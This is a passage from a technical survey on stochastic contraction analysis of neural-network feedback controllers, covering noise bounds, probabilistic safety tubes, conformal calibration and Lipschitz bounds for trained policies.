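((g₁² + g₂²)/(2γ))(m̄/m̲ + m′/(εm̲)).

The analyst can choose any positive ε. A larger ε reduces the second term of the bound but also lowers the contraction rate. In a deterministic system a disturbance does not change the contraction rate, but here strong noise in a rapidly varying metric can reduce it to zero, in which case the theorem gives no bound.

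*Neural Stochastic Contraction Metrics for Learning-based Control and Estimation* reduces the two derivative bounds to one. It assumes that the first derivatives of M are Lipschitz with constant L_m, which directly limits the second derivatives. It also limits the first derivatives, since a metric that always stays between two fixed bounds cannot have a steep slope unless the slope can change quickly. The contraction condition becomes

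Ṁ + MJ + JᵀM + L_m(g₁² + g₂²)(ε + ½)I ⪯ −2cM,

and the lasting mean-square distance is at most

((g₁² + g₂²)(1 + 2/ε)/(2c)) × (m̄/m̲).

With a constant metric, L_m is zero, so ε can go to infinity without loosening the bound. If M is also the identity and both runs have equal noise, the bound is again C/c.

The penalty is small when the noise is weak. In the running example, the noise intensity is 0.0016 for the noisy run and zero for the noise-free run. With L_m = 1, m̲ = 1 and ε = 10, the additional term in the condition is 0.0168. This term lowers the contraction rate by at most 0.0084, and the factor 1 + 2/ε raises the bound by 20 per cent. The metric condition number usually has a larger effect. It multiplies the mean-square bound, so its square root multiplies the RMS deviation, as in the deterministic case.

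Pham and Slotine aimed to remove these penalties. An earlier derivation by Dani, Chung and Hutchinson had measured the distance between the two runs along a straight line. This reduces the rate and enlarges the noise constant, and no choice of the free parameter keeps both close to their original values. Pham and Slotine instead use the geodesic, the shortest path between the two states in the metric. They state that the long-run mean-square distance, measured in the metric, is at most C/c, where C is a bound on tr(GᵀMG), and that this requires no condition on the metric's derivatives.

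That statement fails for the system

dx = −c tanh(x) dt + (s/cosh(x)) dW

with the metric M = cosh²(x). The system contracts at rate c in this metric, and the weighted noise intensity is exactly s², so the stated limit is s²/c. The metric distance between two states p and q is |sinh(p) − sinh(q)|, so it is convenient to follow z = sinh(x). By Itô's formula,

dz = −cz dt + ½s² z/(1 + z²) dt + s dW.

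The middle term comes from the curvature of sinh and pushes z away from zero. For c = s = 1, the long-run mean-square distance between two independent runs is about 1.28, which exceeds the stated limit of 1. The proof is wrong because it accounts for a random step moving the path between the two runs but still evaluates the metric on the old path, and so omits the Itô terms from the metric's derivatives. A theorem with explicit derivative bounds is therefore a better choice when the metric must depend on the state.

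### Errors that persist between readings

A simpler argument covers errors that last too long to count as white noise, and indeed any sensor noise with finite variance. Let r be the deviation, and suppose that the noise-free loop contracts at rate c in ordinary distance. The added-disturbance split gives dr/dt ≤ −cr + ℓ‖v‖ along every path of the noise. If both runs start from the same state, then

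r(t) ≤ ℓ ∫₀ᵗ e^(−c(t−s)) ‖v(s)‖ ds.

The RMS value of a sum is at most the sum of the RMS values, by Minkowski's inequality, and the same holds for integrals. If the RMS size of the sensor error never exceeds s, it follows that

RMS deviation ≤ (ℓ/c) × s.

This is the worst-case bound ℓv̄/c with the RMS error in place of the largest error. The errors need not be Gaussian, independent or zero-mean. The usual condition on the contraction region still applies.

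Because the argument ignores cancellation, it becomes loose for noise that varies quickly. The linear loop dx/dt = −cx + ℓv shows how loose. If v is an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process with standard deviation s and correlation time τ, the exact RMS deviation is

(ℓs/c) × √(cτ/(1 + cτ)).

The bound is too large by the factor √(1 + 1/(cτ)). This factor is close to 1 when errors last much longer than the loop's response time 1/c, and it grows without limit as τ goes to zero. The table gives RMS deviations for the running example, linearised at zero, with ℓ = 4, c = 3 and s = 0.1. The white-noise column uses g = s√(2τ) in the stochastic contraction theorem.

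| Correlation time τ | Exact value | White-noise formula | Finite-variance bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.115 | 0.231 | 0.133 |
| 0.33 | 0.094 | 0.133 | 0.133 |
| 0.1 | 0.064 | 0.073 | 0.133 |
| 0.01 | 0.0228 | 0.0231 | 0.133 |
| 0.001 | 0.0073 | 0.0073 | 0.133 |

For this linear loop, both formulas are valid upper bounds, and the finite-variance bound is smaller when τ exceeds 1/c. For a nonlinear policy, only the finite-variance bound is proven for correlated noise. The white-noise formula is an approximation in that case, so an analyst who uses it for fast noise must justify it separately.

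Kawano and colleagues give a bound for Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise on an input. It applies to noise in the policy's measurement if we treat the sensor error v as the random part of the input and set the input's deterministic part θ to zero. The bound requires contraction at every value of v, which a linear policy can satisfy but the one-neuron policy cannot under Gaussian noise.

The proof joins the noise and the state into one larger system. This system contracts at rate c/2 in a suitably weighted distance if the noise decays at the same rate c as the loop contracts. The stochastic contraction theorem then applies to the pair. For a constant θ and no process noise, the lasting mean-square deviation from the resting point is at most

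2(ℓ²/c²)s².

The finite-variance argument gives half of this bound, and the exact linear value for τ = 1/c is a quarter of it. In the table's example, the three RMS values are 0.189, 0.133 and 0.094. For sensor noise alone, the finite-variance bound is therefore tighter and more general. The theorem of Kawano and colleagues is more useful when white process noise also acts on the state and θ varies in time. Process noise of intensity C then adds C/c to the mean-square bound, and the time-varying θ adds a multiple of (ℓ²/c⁴)‖dθ/dt‖². A free parameter between 0 and 1 sets the weight of each term.

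A real sensor often has both a slowly varying offset and fast independent errors. Suppose that the slow part adds at most β to the state's rate of change in the RMS sense, and the fast part acts as white noise of intensity C. By the same steps as before, the mean-square deviation m obeys

dm/dt ≤ −2cm + 2β√m + C.

Kawano and colleagues derive an inequality of this form for two systems with different deterministic inputs. Setting the right-hand side to zero gives the lasting RMS deviation:

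½[β/c + √((β/c)² + 2C/c)].

In the running example with c = 1.24, a constant offset of 0.1 has β = 0.4 and alone gives a bound of 0.323. Adding independent errors of standard deviation 0.1 every 0.01 units of time raises the bound only to 0.325. At this sampling rate, calibrating the sensor therefore lowers the bound far more than reducing its random errors does. The formula also covers the bias from the policy's curvature, which was at most 0.015 in the command. This bias raises the RMS bound from 0.025 for the independent errors alone to 0.032.

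### Errors that come in bursts

Some sensors are usually accurate but occasionally return a value that is far off. A common model of these errors is compound Poisson noise, also called shot noise, in which jumps of random size occur at random times. A Lévy process can combine such jumps with a Wiener process.

*Incremental Nonlinear Stability Analysis of Stochastic Systems Perturbed by Lévy Noise* (Han and Chung, 2021) extends the mean-square analysis to shot noise, which makes the state jump by bounded amounts. The mean-square deviation from the noise-free run converges at the same rate as the noise-free system, to within a bound that depends on the size and frequency of the jumps. When shot noise and white noise act together, the convergence rate and the bound are each nearly the sum of the values for the two noises separately. These results hold over a fixed, finite time interval with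 finitely many jumps.

The analyst first has to convert a false reading into the jump it causes in the state. In the running example near zero, a false reading changes the command by at most 4, however large the error. If the error lasts for one reading, or 0.01 units of time, it moves the state by at most 0.04. Jumps of size 0.04 with random sign, occurring once per unit of time on average, have an intensity of 1 × 0.04² = 0.0016. Errors with standard deviation 0.1 in all hundred readings over the same period have the same intensity. The jump is limited because the neuron saturates, whereas with a linear policy it would grow in proportion to the error.

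### Faster contraction can mean a larger deviation

The formula C/(2c) seems to favour fast contraction, but a controller usually contracts faster by reacting more strongly to its measurement, and this raises C as well. The running example with a linear policy shows the effect exactly. Let dx/dt = x + u with u = −ky, where y is the state plus white sensor noise of intensity σ, meaning that the noise integrates to σW(t). The closed loop is

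dx = −(k − 1)x dt − kσ dW.

It contracts at rate k − 1 and has noise intensity k²σ². Since the system is linear, the theorem's limit is the exact long-run variance:

k²σ²/(2(k − 1)).

This is smallest at k = 2. For large k it grows roughly in proportion to k, because the noise intensity grows with the square of the gain and the contraction rate only linearly. The last column of the table shows the lasting deviation, kv̄/(k − 1), under a constant sensor offset v̄.

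| Gain k | Contraction rate | Variance under white noise | Deviation under constant offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.1 | 6.05σ² | 11v̄ |
| 2 | 1 | 2σ² | 2v̄ |
| 6 | 5 | 3.6σ² | 1.2v̄ |
| 11 | 10 | 6.05σ² | 1.1v̄ |

Gains of 11 and 1.1 give the same variance under white noise, although the higher gain contracts a hundred times as fast. Under a constant offset, a higher gain always reduces the deviation, but never below the offset. The best gain therefore depends on how long the sensor's errors last. For Ornstein-Uhlenbeck errors with correlation time τ below 0.5, the variance is smallest at k = 1 + 1/(1 − 2τ), which is 2 for very short errors and 3 for τ = 0.25. When τ is 0.5 or more, raising the gain always lowers the variance.

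Process noise also favours a higher gain, because the policy does not amplify it. If white process noise of strength ρ also acts on the state, the variance becomes (ρ² + k²σ²)/(2(k − 1)), which is smallest at k = 1 + √(1 + ρ²/σ²). When the process noise is five times as strong as the sensor noise, the best gain is about 6.1. An analyst who tests a controller only with process noise would conclude that the gain should be as high as possible.

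Pham and colleagues point out the same trade-off for observers. In one of their examples, an observer estimates an object's velocity and acceleration from noisy position measurements. It has a tuning parameter α and contracts at rate α/2. With α = 1 and noise intensity 10, their bound on the lasting mean-square error is 200, and solving the linear equations gives an exact value of 150. Doubling α doubles the contraction rate but raises the bound to about 4,600 and the exact value to 3,600.

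## From an average to a probability for a whole run

A small mean-square deviation does not rule out rare, large deviations. Suppose one controller follows its noise-free run exactly 99.9 per cent of the time and is 1.83 units away from it the rest of the time, while another is always 0.058 units away. Both have an RMS deviation of 0.058 units, but only the second is safe if an obstacle lies half a unit from the path.

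By Markov's inequality, the probability that a nonnegative quantity reaches a positive value a is at most its mean divided by a. If the squared deviation has mean m, the deviation therefore reaches r with probability at most m/r². Setting the radius r to √(m/δ) keeps this failure probability at most a chosen δ. The first controller above reaches this limit exactly, so the mean square alone can't justify a smaller radius.

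Suppose the one-neuron controller reads its sensor every 0.05 units of time, with an independent Gaussian error of standard deviation 0.1 in each reading. At the contraction rate of 1.24, which holds on |x| ≤ 0.8, each step multiplies a gap by at most L = 1 − 0.05 × 1.24 = 0.938. The sensor error adds noise of scale at most 4 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.02 per step. If that rate held everywhere, the long-run mean-square deviation would be at most 0.02²/(1 − 0.938²) = 0.0033, an RMS deviation of 0.058. For δ = 0.001, Markov's inequality then gives a radius of 1.83, which is too large to be useful because the loop stops contracting at |x| = 1.32.

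### The averaged moment generating function

Gaussian tails fall much faster than 1/r². The usual way to prove such fast decay for a random vector X is to bound its moment generating function, E exp(λ⟨e, X⟩). Sub-Gaussian noise is defined by a bound on this expression for every unit vector e. Because the exponential grows so quickly, a bound on its mean makes large values of ⟨e, X⟩ very unlikely.

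This method does not work directly on the deviation of a nonlinear loop. The mean of the noisy runs usually differs from the noise-free run, so the deviation has a nonzero mean and cannot be sub-Gaussian. Contraction also limits only the length of a gap, so the gap's component in a direction e can still grow if the loop rotates the gap towards e.

Jafarpour, Liu and Chen solve both problems by averaging over all directions. The "averaged moment generating function" in the work of Jafarpour and colleagues is the mean of

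Φ_λ(x) = the average of exp(λ⟨e, x⟩) over all unit vectors e.

In one dimension the only unit vectors are 1 and −1, so Φ_λ(x) = cosh(λx). In three dimensions Φ_λ(x) = sinh(λ‖x‖)/(λ‖x‖). In every dimension Φ_λ depends only on the length of x and increases with it, so shortening a gap lowers Φ_λ.

The proof is shortest in discrete time. Let z be the gap between the noisy run and the noise-free run. The noise-free part of the update turns z into a vector β no longer than L‖z‖, and the noise then adds a sub-Gaussian vector w of scale σ. Averaging over w alone gives

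E Φ_λ(β + w) ≤ exp(λ²σ²/2) Φ_λ(β) ≤ exp(λ²σ²/2) Φ_λ(Lz).

The first inequality applies the sub-Gaussian definition in each direction e, and the second holds because β is no longer than Lz. Since Φ_λ(Lz) is the same as Φ_(λL)(z), the step can be repeated. If both runs start from the same state, then after t steps

E Φ_λ(z) ≤ exp(λ²Ψ/2), with Ψ = σ²(1 − L^(2t))/(1 − L²).

Markov's inequality now does its work on Φ_λ instead of on the square. In one dimension, the probability that |z| reaches r is at most exp(λ²Ψ/2)/cosh(λr), which is less than 2 exp(λ²Ψ/2 − λr). The best choice is λ = r/Ψ, and the probability is then at most 2 exp(−r²/(2Ψ)). The radius for failure probability δ is therefore

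r = √(2Ψ log(2/δ)),

where log is the natural logarithm. For n dimensions, Liu and colleagues prove that the deviation at any one step t is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

√(Ψ(ε₁n + ε₂ log(1/δ))).

The constants ε₁ and ε₂ depend on a number ε, which the analyst can choose between 0 and 1. In *Safety Verification of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems via Probabilistic Tube*, Liu, Jafarpour and Chen (2025) use the improved values ε₁ = log(1/(1 − ε²))/ε² and ε₂ = 2/ε². With ten dimensions and δ = 0.001, the best ε gives a radius of 6.1√Ψ, compared with 100√Ψ from Markov's inequality and 5.4√Ψ for a Gaussian vector with variance Ψ in each coordinate. For white noise in continuous time, the same formula holds with Ψ = σ²(1 − e^(−2ct))/(2c), where σ is the noise strength in the strongest direction.

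The radius thus grows with √log(1/δ) instead of √(1/δ). Jafarpour and colleagues point out that at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ these factors are 4.8 and 100,000. The table gives the long-run radii for the running example, still assuming that the rate of 1.24 holds everywhere. The last column gives the radius that would be needed if the deviation were Gaussian with variance Ψ.

| Failure probability δ | Markov | Averaged moment generating function | Gaussian |
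|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| 0.001 | 1.83 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 58 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 5,800 | 0.40 | 0.37 |

A linear loop with Gaussian noise can have exactly the deviation in the last column, so the bound cannot be tightened much without further assumptions about the loop.

### Noise that depends on the state

The discrete-time theorem assumes that the noise w is independent of the state, but the effect of sensor noise depends on the state because it varies with the policy's slope. If the sensor errors are independent and Gaussian, however, the difference between the command and the averaged policy π̄ has mean zero and scale at most L_π·s at every state.

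The proof fixes the current state and then averages over the noise, so w only has to be sub-Gaussian given the current state. The theorem therefore applies to sensor noise if the update with π̄ replaces the noise-free update. If the command enters the system linearly, σ is the product of the time step, the norm of the input matrix and L_π·s. This product is the 0.02 in the example.

The factor L must then hold for the loop with π̄. In the example, averaging improves the contraction rate at x = 0.8 by less than 0.01. The analyst also adds to the radius the deviation caused by the policy's curvature, which is at most 0.012.

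The errors don't have to be Gaussian if they are independent and never exceed v̄. The command's component in any direction then stays within an interval of width 2L_π·v̄, so by Hoeffding's lemma for bounded random variables, the remainder has a scale of at most L_π·v̄. The proof fails for errors that persist between readings, because the remainder then doesn't have mean zero at every state.

### From one instant to every instant

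The radius of 0.23 applies to one instant chosen in advance. Over a long run, the state has many chances to exceed it. Jafarpour and colleagues overlook this in a simulated example. They compute a bound with δ = 0.001 for each instant of a vehicle's path and conclude that the vehicle avoids every obstacle for five units of time with probability 99.9 per cent. The bounds do not imply that probability for the whole path, because failures at different instants may occur in different runs, so their probabilities can add up.

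For a digital controller, the union bound gives a valid answer. The probability that at least one of T events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so it is enough to allow each step a failure probability of δ/T. In one dimension the radius becomes

r = √(2Ψ log(2T/δ)).

If the unit of time in the running example is one second, the controller takes 72,000 readings in an hour. For a total failure probability δ of 0.001, the radius is 0.058 × √(2 log(144,000,000)), or about 0.35. Covering 72,000 instants instead of one increases the radius by only a little more than half. Markov's inequality, with δ divided in the same way, would give a radius of 490.

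The union bound counts neighbouring steps as separate chances to fail, although a large deviation usually lasts for about the loop's response time, here 16 steps. This enlarges the radius only slightly, since counting one chance per 16 steps would still give 0.33. More frequent readings reduce the radius even though they add steps. With a reading every 0.01 seconds, an hour has 360,000 readings and the radius is 0.16. The analyst does not have to check the moments between readings, because the command is constant then, and in this example that keeps the gap between two digital runs within the range of its values at the two readings.

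A simpler approach is to find a size that the sensor error is unlikely to exceed during the run and put it into the worst-case bound. In the hour-long example, all 72,000 errors stay below 0.61 with probability at least 0.999, and the worst-case bound is 4 × 0.61/1.24, or 1.98. Liu and colleagues show in their discrete-time work that this bound is always looser than the one from the averaged moment generating function, because it ignores cancellation between errors. But it still holds for errors that persist between readings, when the tighter bound is unavailable.

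Continuous time has infinitely many instants, so the union bound alone gives no useful bound. Liu and colleagues construct a "probabilistic tube", a radius r(t) that the deviation stays below at all times up to T with probability at least 1 − δ. They use supermartingales, random quantities whose expected future value is never higher than their present value. By Doob's inequality, the probability that a non-negative supermartingale with initial value M₀ ever reaches a level a is at most M₀/a, and this bound covers every instant. If noise-free gaps never grow, the expected value of Φ_λ of the gap grows at a relative rate of at most λ²σ²/2. Multiplying Φ_λ of the gap by exp(−λ²σ²t/2) cancels this growth and produces a supermartingale.

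For a loop whose gaps neither grow nor shrink, the resulting radius for the whole run equals the radius for its last instant alone. For a contracting loop, the same method gives a tube that is far too wide early in the run, by a factor of roughly e^(cT). With c = 0.5 and T = 10, this factor is 148. Liu and colleagues therefore divide the run into windows of length h. At the start of each window, the single-instant bound limits the distance between the noisy run and the noise-free run. From the noisy state at that moment they start a fresh noise-free run. Contraction brings the fresh run closer to the original one, while the supermartingale bound keeps the noisy run near the fresh one until the window ends. A union bound over all windows gives the radius

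r(t) = σ × [√(1 − e^(−2ct)) + √(e^(2ch) − 1)]/√(2c) × √(ε₁n + ε₂ log(2T/(δh))).

Shorter windows reduce the second term in the square brackets but increase the logarithm. For the white-noise version of the running example, windows of 0.001 seconds give a tube of radius 0.41 for an hour-long run, compared with 0.35 for the digital calculation. The method also works in discrete time, where it improves on the plain union bound only if contraction per step is very weak. In the paper's examples, the best window is a single step for L = 0.99 and 19 steps for L = 0.9999.

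These results assume a constant contraction rate. *Concentration of Stochastic System Trajectories with Time-varying Contraction Conditions* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) extends both the single-instant bound and the tube to rates and metrics that change with time. The rate can be negative for a while, so that gaps grow, as long as the bound accounts for the growth. This suits a controller that follows a moving reference and contracts better on some parts of the path than on others. The metric can vary with time but not with the state, which avoids the extra Itô terms that made state-dependent metrics difficult for the mean-square bound.

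### Contraction on a region only

Like the mean-square theorem, the theorems in this section assume contraction at every state. As before, the analyst can apply them to a loop altered outside the region so that it contracts everywhere.

For a digital controller this is easy in any number of dimensions. If the state is outside the region, the altered loop moves it to the nearest point of the region, then applies the real update, including the noise. Moving two points to their nearest points in a convex set never increases the distance between them, so the altered loop has the same factor L everywhere. The policy's Lipschitz constant must still hold for all possible readings, because a Gaussian error can put the reading far outside the region even when the state is inside it.

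The real and altered runs use the same sensor errors and are identical up to and including the first step outside the region, so if the real run leaves, the altered run leaves at the same step. The probability that the real run leaves is therefore at most the probability that the altered run strays far enough from its noise-free counterpart to cross the edge. The theorem bounds this second probability.

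If the one-neuron controller starts within 0.3 of zero, its noise-free run stays there, so the noisy run must deviate by more than 0.5 to leave |x| ≤ 0.8. The probability of such a deviation at any given step is at most 2 exp(−0.5²/(2 × 0.0033)), or about 10⁻¹⁶. Adding this bound over the 72,000 steps of an hour shows that the probability of leaving the range at any time in that hour is less than 10⁻¹¹.

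The hour-long radius of 0.35 needs no extra allowance for the run leaving the region. If the altered run stays within 0.35 of its noise-free counterpart throughout the hour, it never gets further than 0.65 from zero, so it stays in the region and coincides with the real run. After allowing 0.012 for the policy's curvature, the real run stays within 0.37 of the original noise-free run for the whole hour with probability at least 0.999.

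A smaller region can give a better result. On |x| ≤ 0.6, the contraction rate is 1.84 and the radius for an hour-long run falls to 0.29. Since 0.3 + 0.29 is less than 0.6, the argument still holds. The region can't shrink much further and still contain the tube.

The radius grows slowly with time, and with the original region a radius of 0.43 is enough for a year of continuous operation. But no finite radius works for all time. From any state, fifteen sufficiently wrong readings in a row push the state past 4, where the loop diverges. With Gaussian errors, the probability of such a sequence is extremely small but not zero. An endless run has infinitely many separate chances for one to occur, so the state eventually diverges with probability 1. A guarantee for all time requires a limit on the size of the errors, such as the limit of 0.1 that gave the worst-case bound of 0.32.

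### Shrinking the safe set

A tube lets the analyst check the safety of a noisy loop without simulating noise. Liu and colleagues' method, "set erosion", removes from the set of safe states every state closer than the tube's radius to an unsafe one. If the noise-free run stays in the remaining set, the noisy run stays in the original safe set with probability at least 1 − δ.

Suppose the one-neuron controller has to keep the state within 0.7 of zero for an hour. Removing a margin of 0.37 leaves |x| ≤ 0.33. Noise-free runs that start within 0.3 of zero stay inside this smaller set, so the controller meets the requirement with probability at least 0.999. A margin of 1.83 would remove the whole safe set.

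The same difference appeared when Liu and colleagues tested a chain of three masses connected by springs and nonlinear dampers. A predictive controller, which repeatedly plans ahead by solving an optimisation problem, had to keep the masses apart and limit the speed of one of them. With an erosion radius based on Markov's inequality, the controller found no feasible plan for any δ below 0.04. With the new tube, it found feasible plans at δ = 0.002, and all 3,000 simulated runs met the constraints. Liu's team also returned to the vehicle model of Jafarpour and colleagues, this time with a bound for the whole run at δ = 0.001, and none of the 5,000 simulated runs hit an obstacle.

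If the true failure probability were 0.001, the chance of seeing no failures in 5,000 runs would be less than 1 per cent, so the vehicle was probably safer than the bound required. Simulation can replace the bound at such levels of risk, but smaller risks require many more runs. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure probability is at most one in a million, an engineer needs about three million runs without a failure.

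### Noise with an unknown distribution

The hour-long calculation gives each reading a failure probability of about 10⁻⁸. It assumes that the sensor's errors have Gaussian tails down to that probability, which few datasets are large enough to confirm. Some errors clearly have heavier tails or get larger as the state grows.

A sensor's error may, for example, be proportional to the quantity it measures. In a linear loop, such an error multiplies the state by a random matrix at each step. Moussa, Ito and Ishii (2026), in *Concentration-Based Probabilistic Reachability for Linear Systems under Multiplicative Uncertainty and Additive Noise*, treat this case for bounded random matrices that are independent between steps. Their sub-Gaussian bound must allow for the worst matrix at every step. They also derive a sub-exponential bound, which limits the moment generating function only for small λ.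 This lets them use an average over the matrices, but for small δ the margin grows with log(1/δ) instead of its square root. In their three-state example, the sub-exponential margin after nine steps is smaller than the sub-Gaussian margin when δ is above about 0.0045, and larger when δ is below that. A bound based only on the covariance becomes much looser than both as δ decreases.

If the analyst has recorded noise but does not know its distribution, another option is the "statistical contraction" of D'Silva and Tsukamoto (2026), in *Statistical Contraction for Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization of Non-Gaussian Stochastic Systems*. Their method also tolerates a learned metric and policy that do not quite satisfy the contraction condition. It simulates the closed loop with K recorded noise sequences, each along a different reference path. At each step i it measures the size of the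 noise, wᵢ, and the amount bᵢ by which the gap to the reference failed to shrink by the intended factor L. The score of a run at step k is

S = Σ L^(k−1−i) (bᵢ + wᵢ), summed over the steps i before k.

By the triangle inequality, the distance from the reference at step k is at most S. The weights shown here, L^(k−1−i), follow from the recursion in the proof. The published formula uses Lⁱ instead, which gives the oldest errors the most weight.

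The next step is conformal prediction, a statistical method that assumes nothing about the shape of the scores' distribution. It sorts the K scores from smallest to largest and uses the one at position (1 − δ)(K + 1), rounded up, as the radius. A new run's score exceeds this radius with probability at most δ if it is exchangeable with the others, meaning that every ordering of the K + 1 scores is equally likely. With 20 runs and δ = 0.1, the radius is the 19th smallest score. For δ = 0.001, the method needs at least 999 runs.

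Exchangeability is doubtful here because the calibration runs follow randomly generated reference paths, whereas in use an optimiser chooses the path. D'Silva and Tsukamoto therefore add a term for the coverage gap, which measures how much the two distributions of scores differ, and assume that the gap is below a known limit. They acknowledge that nobody can know this limit in advance, and in their experiments they make no allowance for the gap. The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets. Even if 20 calibration runs are exchangeable with the new one, there is a 39 per cent chance that the radius they produce covers less than 90 per cent of future runs.

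D'Silva and Tsukamoto tested the method on a simulated car that had to pass an obstacle and a wall in 200 steps, with an allowed failure probability of 0.1 at each step. They used uniform noise and then a mixture of three Gaussians, with 20 calibration runs for each. In 200 test runs, the highest failure rate at any step was 0 per cent for the uniform noise and 1.5 per cent for the mixture. The corresponding rates were 10 and 20.5 per cent for a method that linearises the car's dynamics and treats the noise as Gaussian.

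They also flew a small drone through obstacles 15 times, and it stayed within the predicted sets on every flight. This is weaker evidence because they drew the calibration samples from a Gaussian fitted to data from earlier flights, so the test relied on assumptions about the distribution. Also, a drone that left the sets on one flight in ten would still have a 21 per cent chance of staying within them on all 15 flights.

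The guarantee applies to each time step separately, so with an allowance of 10 per cent at each of 200 steps, every run could still fail at some step. For a guarantee over the whole run, an analyst can score each run by its largest score at any step, and the same ranking argument then covers all steps at once. The method accounts for process noise but not sensor noise. To include sensor noise, the analyst would have to replay recorded sensor errors through the policy and count the resulting change in the state as part of wᵢ.

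## Bounding how strongly a trained policy reacts to its input

The bounds so far on the worst-case deviation, the RMS deviation and the radius of the probabilistic tube are all proportional to the policy's Lipschitz constant L_π, which enters through the noise gain ℓ. For the one-neuron policy, the formula gives L_π = 4 directly. A trained network may have thousands of weights, and the analyst has to compute a bound on L_π from them. If that bound is eight times too large, each of the three deviation bounds is also eight times too large, and if it is smaller than L_π, they are invalid.

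### The product of layer norms

A layer of a neural network multiplies its input by a weight matrix, adds a bias vector and applies an activation function such as tanh or ReLU to each entry. The multiplication stretches the difference between two inputs by at most the matrix's spectral norm, which is its largest singular value. The bias cancels out of the difference, and tanh and ReLU never enlarge the difference. The product of the layers' spectral norms is therefore an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, call this the "trivial bound" and cite networks for which it is too large by factors from 100 to more than 10²⁰.

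A policy with two hidden ReLU units shows where the excess comes from:

h₁ = ReLU(y + 1), h₂ = ReLU(8y − 8), u = 4 − 4h₁ + 0.5h₂.

For readings between −1 and 1, only the first unit is on, and u = −4y. Above 1, the second unit adds a slope of 0.5 × 8 = 4, which cancels the first unit's slope of −4, so the command stays at −4. Below −1, both units are off and the command is 4. The policy is a piecewise linear version of −4 tanh(y), and its true Lipschitz constant is also 4. Its weight matrices are the column (1, 8) and the row (−4, 0.5), with spectral norms of 8.06 and 4.03. Their product is 32.5, about eight times the true constant.

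In the loop dx/dt = x + u, this excess determines whether the analyst gets a guarantee. The noise-free loop contracts at rate 3 on |x| ≤ 1. With L_π = 4 and sensor errors of at most 0.1, the deviation is at most 4 × 0.1/3 = 0.133, and a constant offset reaches this bound. With 32.5 in place of 4, the bound is 1.08. That is more than the distance from zero to the edge of the region, so the analyst can't show that the noisy run stays where the loop contracts.

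Part of the excess comes from how the weights are scaled. Multiplying a ReLU unit's input weights and bias by a positive number, and dividing its output weights by the same number, leaves the policy unchanged. In the example, suitable factors turn the weight matrices into (2, 2) and (−2, 2), whose norms multiply to 8. Kuang and colleagues optimised these factors for a three-layer network of width 100 that recognises handwritten digits, which reduced the product of the norms from 26.78 to 21.94 in 31 seconds. A method based on semidefinite programming gave a bound of 17.88 but took almost five minutes.

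### Semidefinite bounds from activation slopes

The remaining factor of two in the example comes from ignoring signs. The product bound allows an activation's slope to be anywhere between −1 and 1, and with such slopes the effects of the two units could add up. But ReLU and tanh never decrease, so their slopes lie between 0 and 1.

To use this fact, take two readings that differ by a. Let pᵢ be the resulting difference in the input of unit i, and qᵢ the difference in its output. Because the slope is between 0 and 1, qᵢ lies between 0 and pᵢ, and so

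qᵢ(pᵢ − qᵢ) ≥ 0.

In the example p₁ = a, p₂ = 8a, and the commands differ by −4q₁ + 0.5q₂. Multiplying out both sides confirms that

16a² − (−4q₁ + 0.5q₂)² = 32q₁(a − q₁) + 0.5q₂(8a − q₂) + (4a − 4q₁ − 0.5q₂)².

The first two terms on the right are non-negative because of the slopes, and the last is a square, so the left side is also non-negative. The commands therefore differ by at most 4|a|, and 4 is the true constant.

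LipSDP, introduced by Fazlyab and colleagues in 2019, automates the search for such proofs. It assigns a non-negative multiplier to each hidden unit (32 and 0.5 in the example) and searches for the smallest constant that can be proved with such multipliers. This is a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem in which a matrix that depends linearly on the unknowns must have no negative eigenvalues. Such problems are convex, so a solver can find the best multipliers. But the matrix has a row for every neuron, so the amount of computation soon becomes large as the network grows.

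*Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) reviews several versions of LipSDP that need less computation or memory. ECLipsE solves one small semidefinite program per layer, and its bounds are usually almost as tight as LipSDP's. ECLipsE-Fast replaces each small program with a formula, which makes it much faster but gives looser bounds. EP-LipSDP reaches the same optimum as LipSDP with an algorithm that needs less memory.

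All of these methods ignore the biases. Suppose that the second unit in the example switches on at −1 instead of 1, so that h₂ = ReLU(8y + 8). The two units then cancel everywhere, so the command is always 4 and the true Lipschitz constant is 0, but the bound is still 4. Kuang and colleagues show that this kind of excess can grow in proportion to the width of a layer and compound from layer to layer. They also give the chain ReLU(−1000 ReLU(1000x)), whose output is always zero. Its product bound is a million, and knowing only that each ReLU's slope is between 0 and 1 does not rule that value out.

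### Bounds for a limited range of readings

Biases determine which units are active at a given reading, so a bound for a limited range of readings can take them into account. By the chain rule, the slope of a network with L layers is

∂π/∂y = W_L D_(L−1) W_(L−1) ⋯ D₁ W₁,

with one more factor D_L in front if the last layer also has an activation. Each W is a weight matrix, and each D is a diagonal matrix of activation slopes at that reading. The simplest local method starts with an interval for each reading and computes an interval for every neuron's input, layer by layer. It converts these into intervals for the activation slopes and multiplies the matrices using interval arithmetic. The largest norm that the resulting intervals allow is a valid Lipschitz bound for the whole range.

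For readings between −0.9 and 0.9, the first unit in the example has an input between 0.1 and 1.9, so it is always on. The second has an input between −15.2 and −0.8, so it is always off. The slope is therefore exactly −4 over this range. For readings between 2 and 3, both units are on and the slope is 0, but the global bound is still 4.

On |y| ≤ 3, either unit may be on or off, and the interval method gives slopes from −4 to 4. No reading produces a slope of +4, which would require the second unit to be on while the first is off, but the method includes it because it treats each neuron separately. Linear bound propagation reduces this overestimation by bounding each neuron above and below by linear functions of the network's input, which preserves some of the dependence between neurons. Splitting the range also helps, and after splits at −1 and 1, even plain intervals are exact here. Kuang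 and colleagues note that bound propagation becomes uninformative over large regions, while in small enough regions the local constant can be computed efficiently to high accuracy.

Smooth activations such as tanh allow a different local bound. If the policy's slope changes by at most K per unit of distance, then within a distance r of a central reading, the size of the slope is at most its size at the centre plus Kr. The one-neuron policy has a slope of size 0.11 at y = 2.5, and K is 3.08, so between y = 2 and y = 3 the size of its slope is at most 0.11 + 3.08 × 0.5 = 1.65. This is above the true maximum of 0.28 on that interval but below the global constant of 4.

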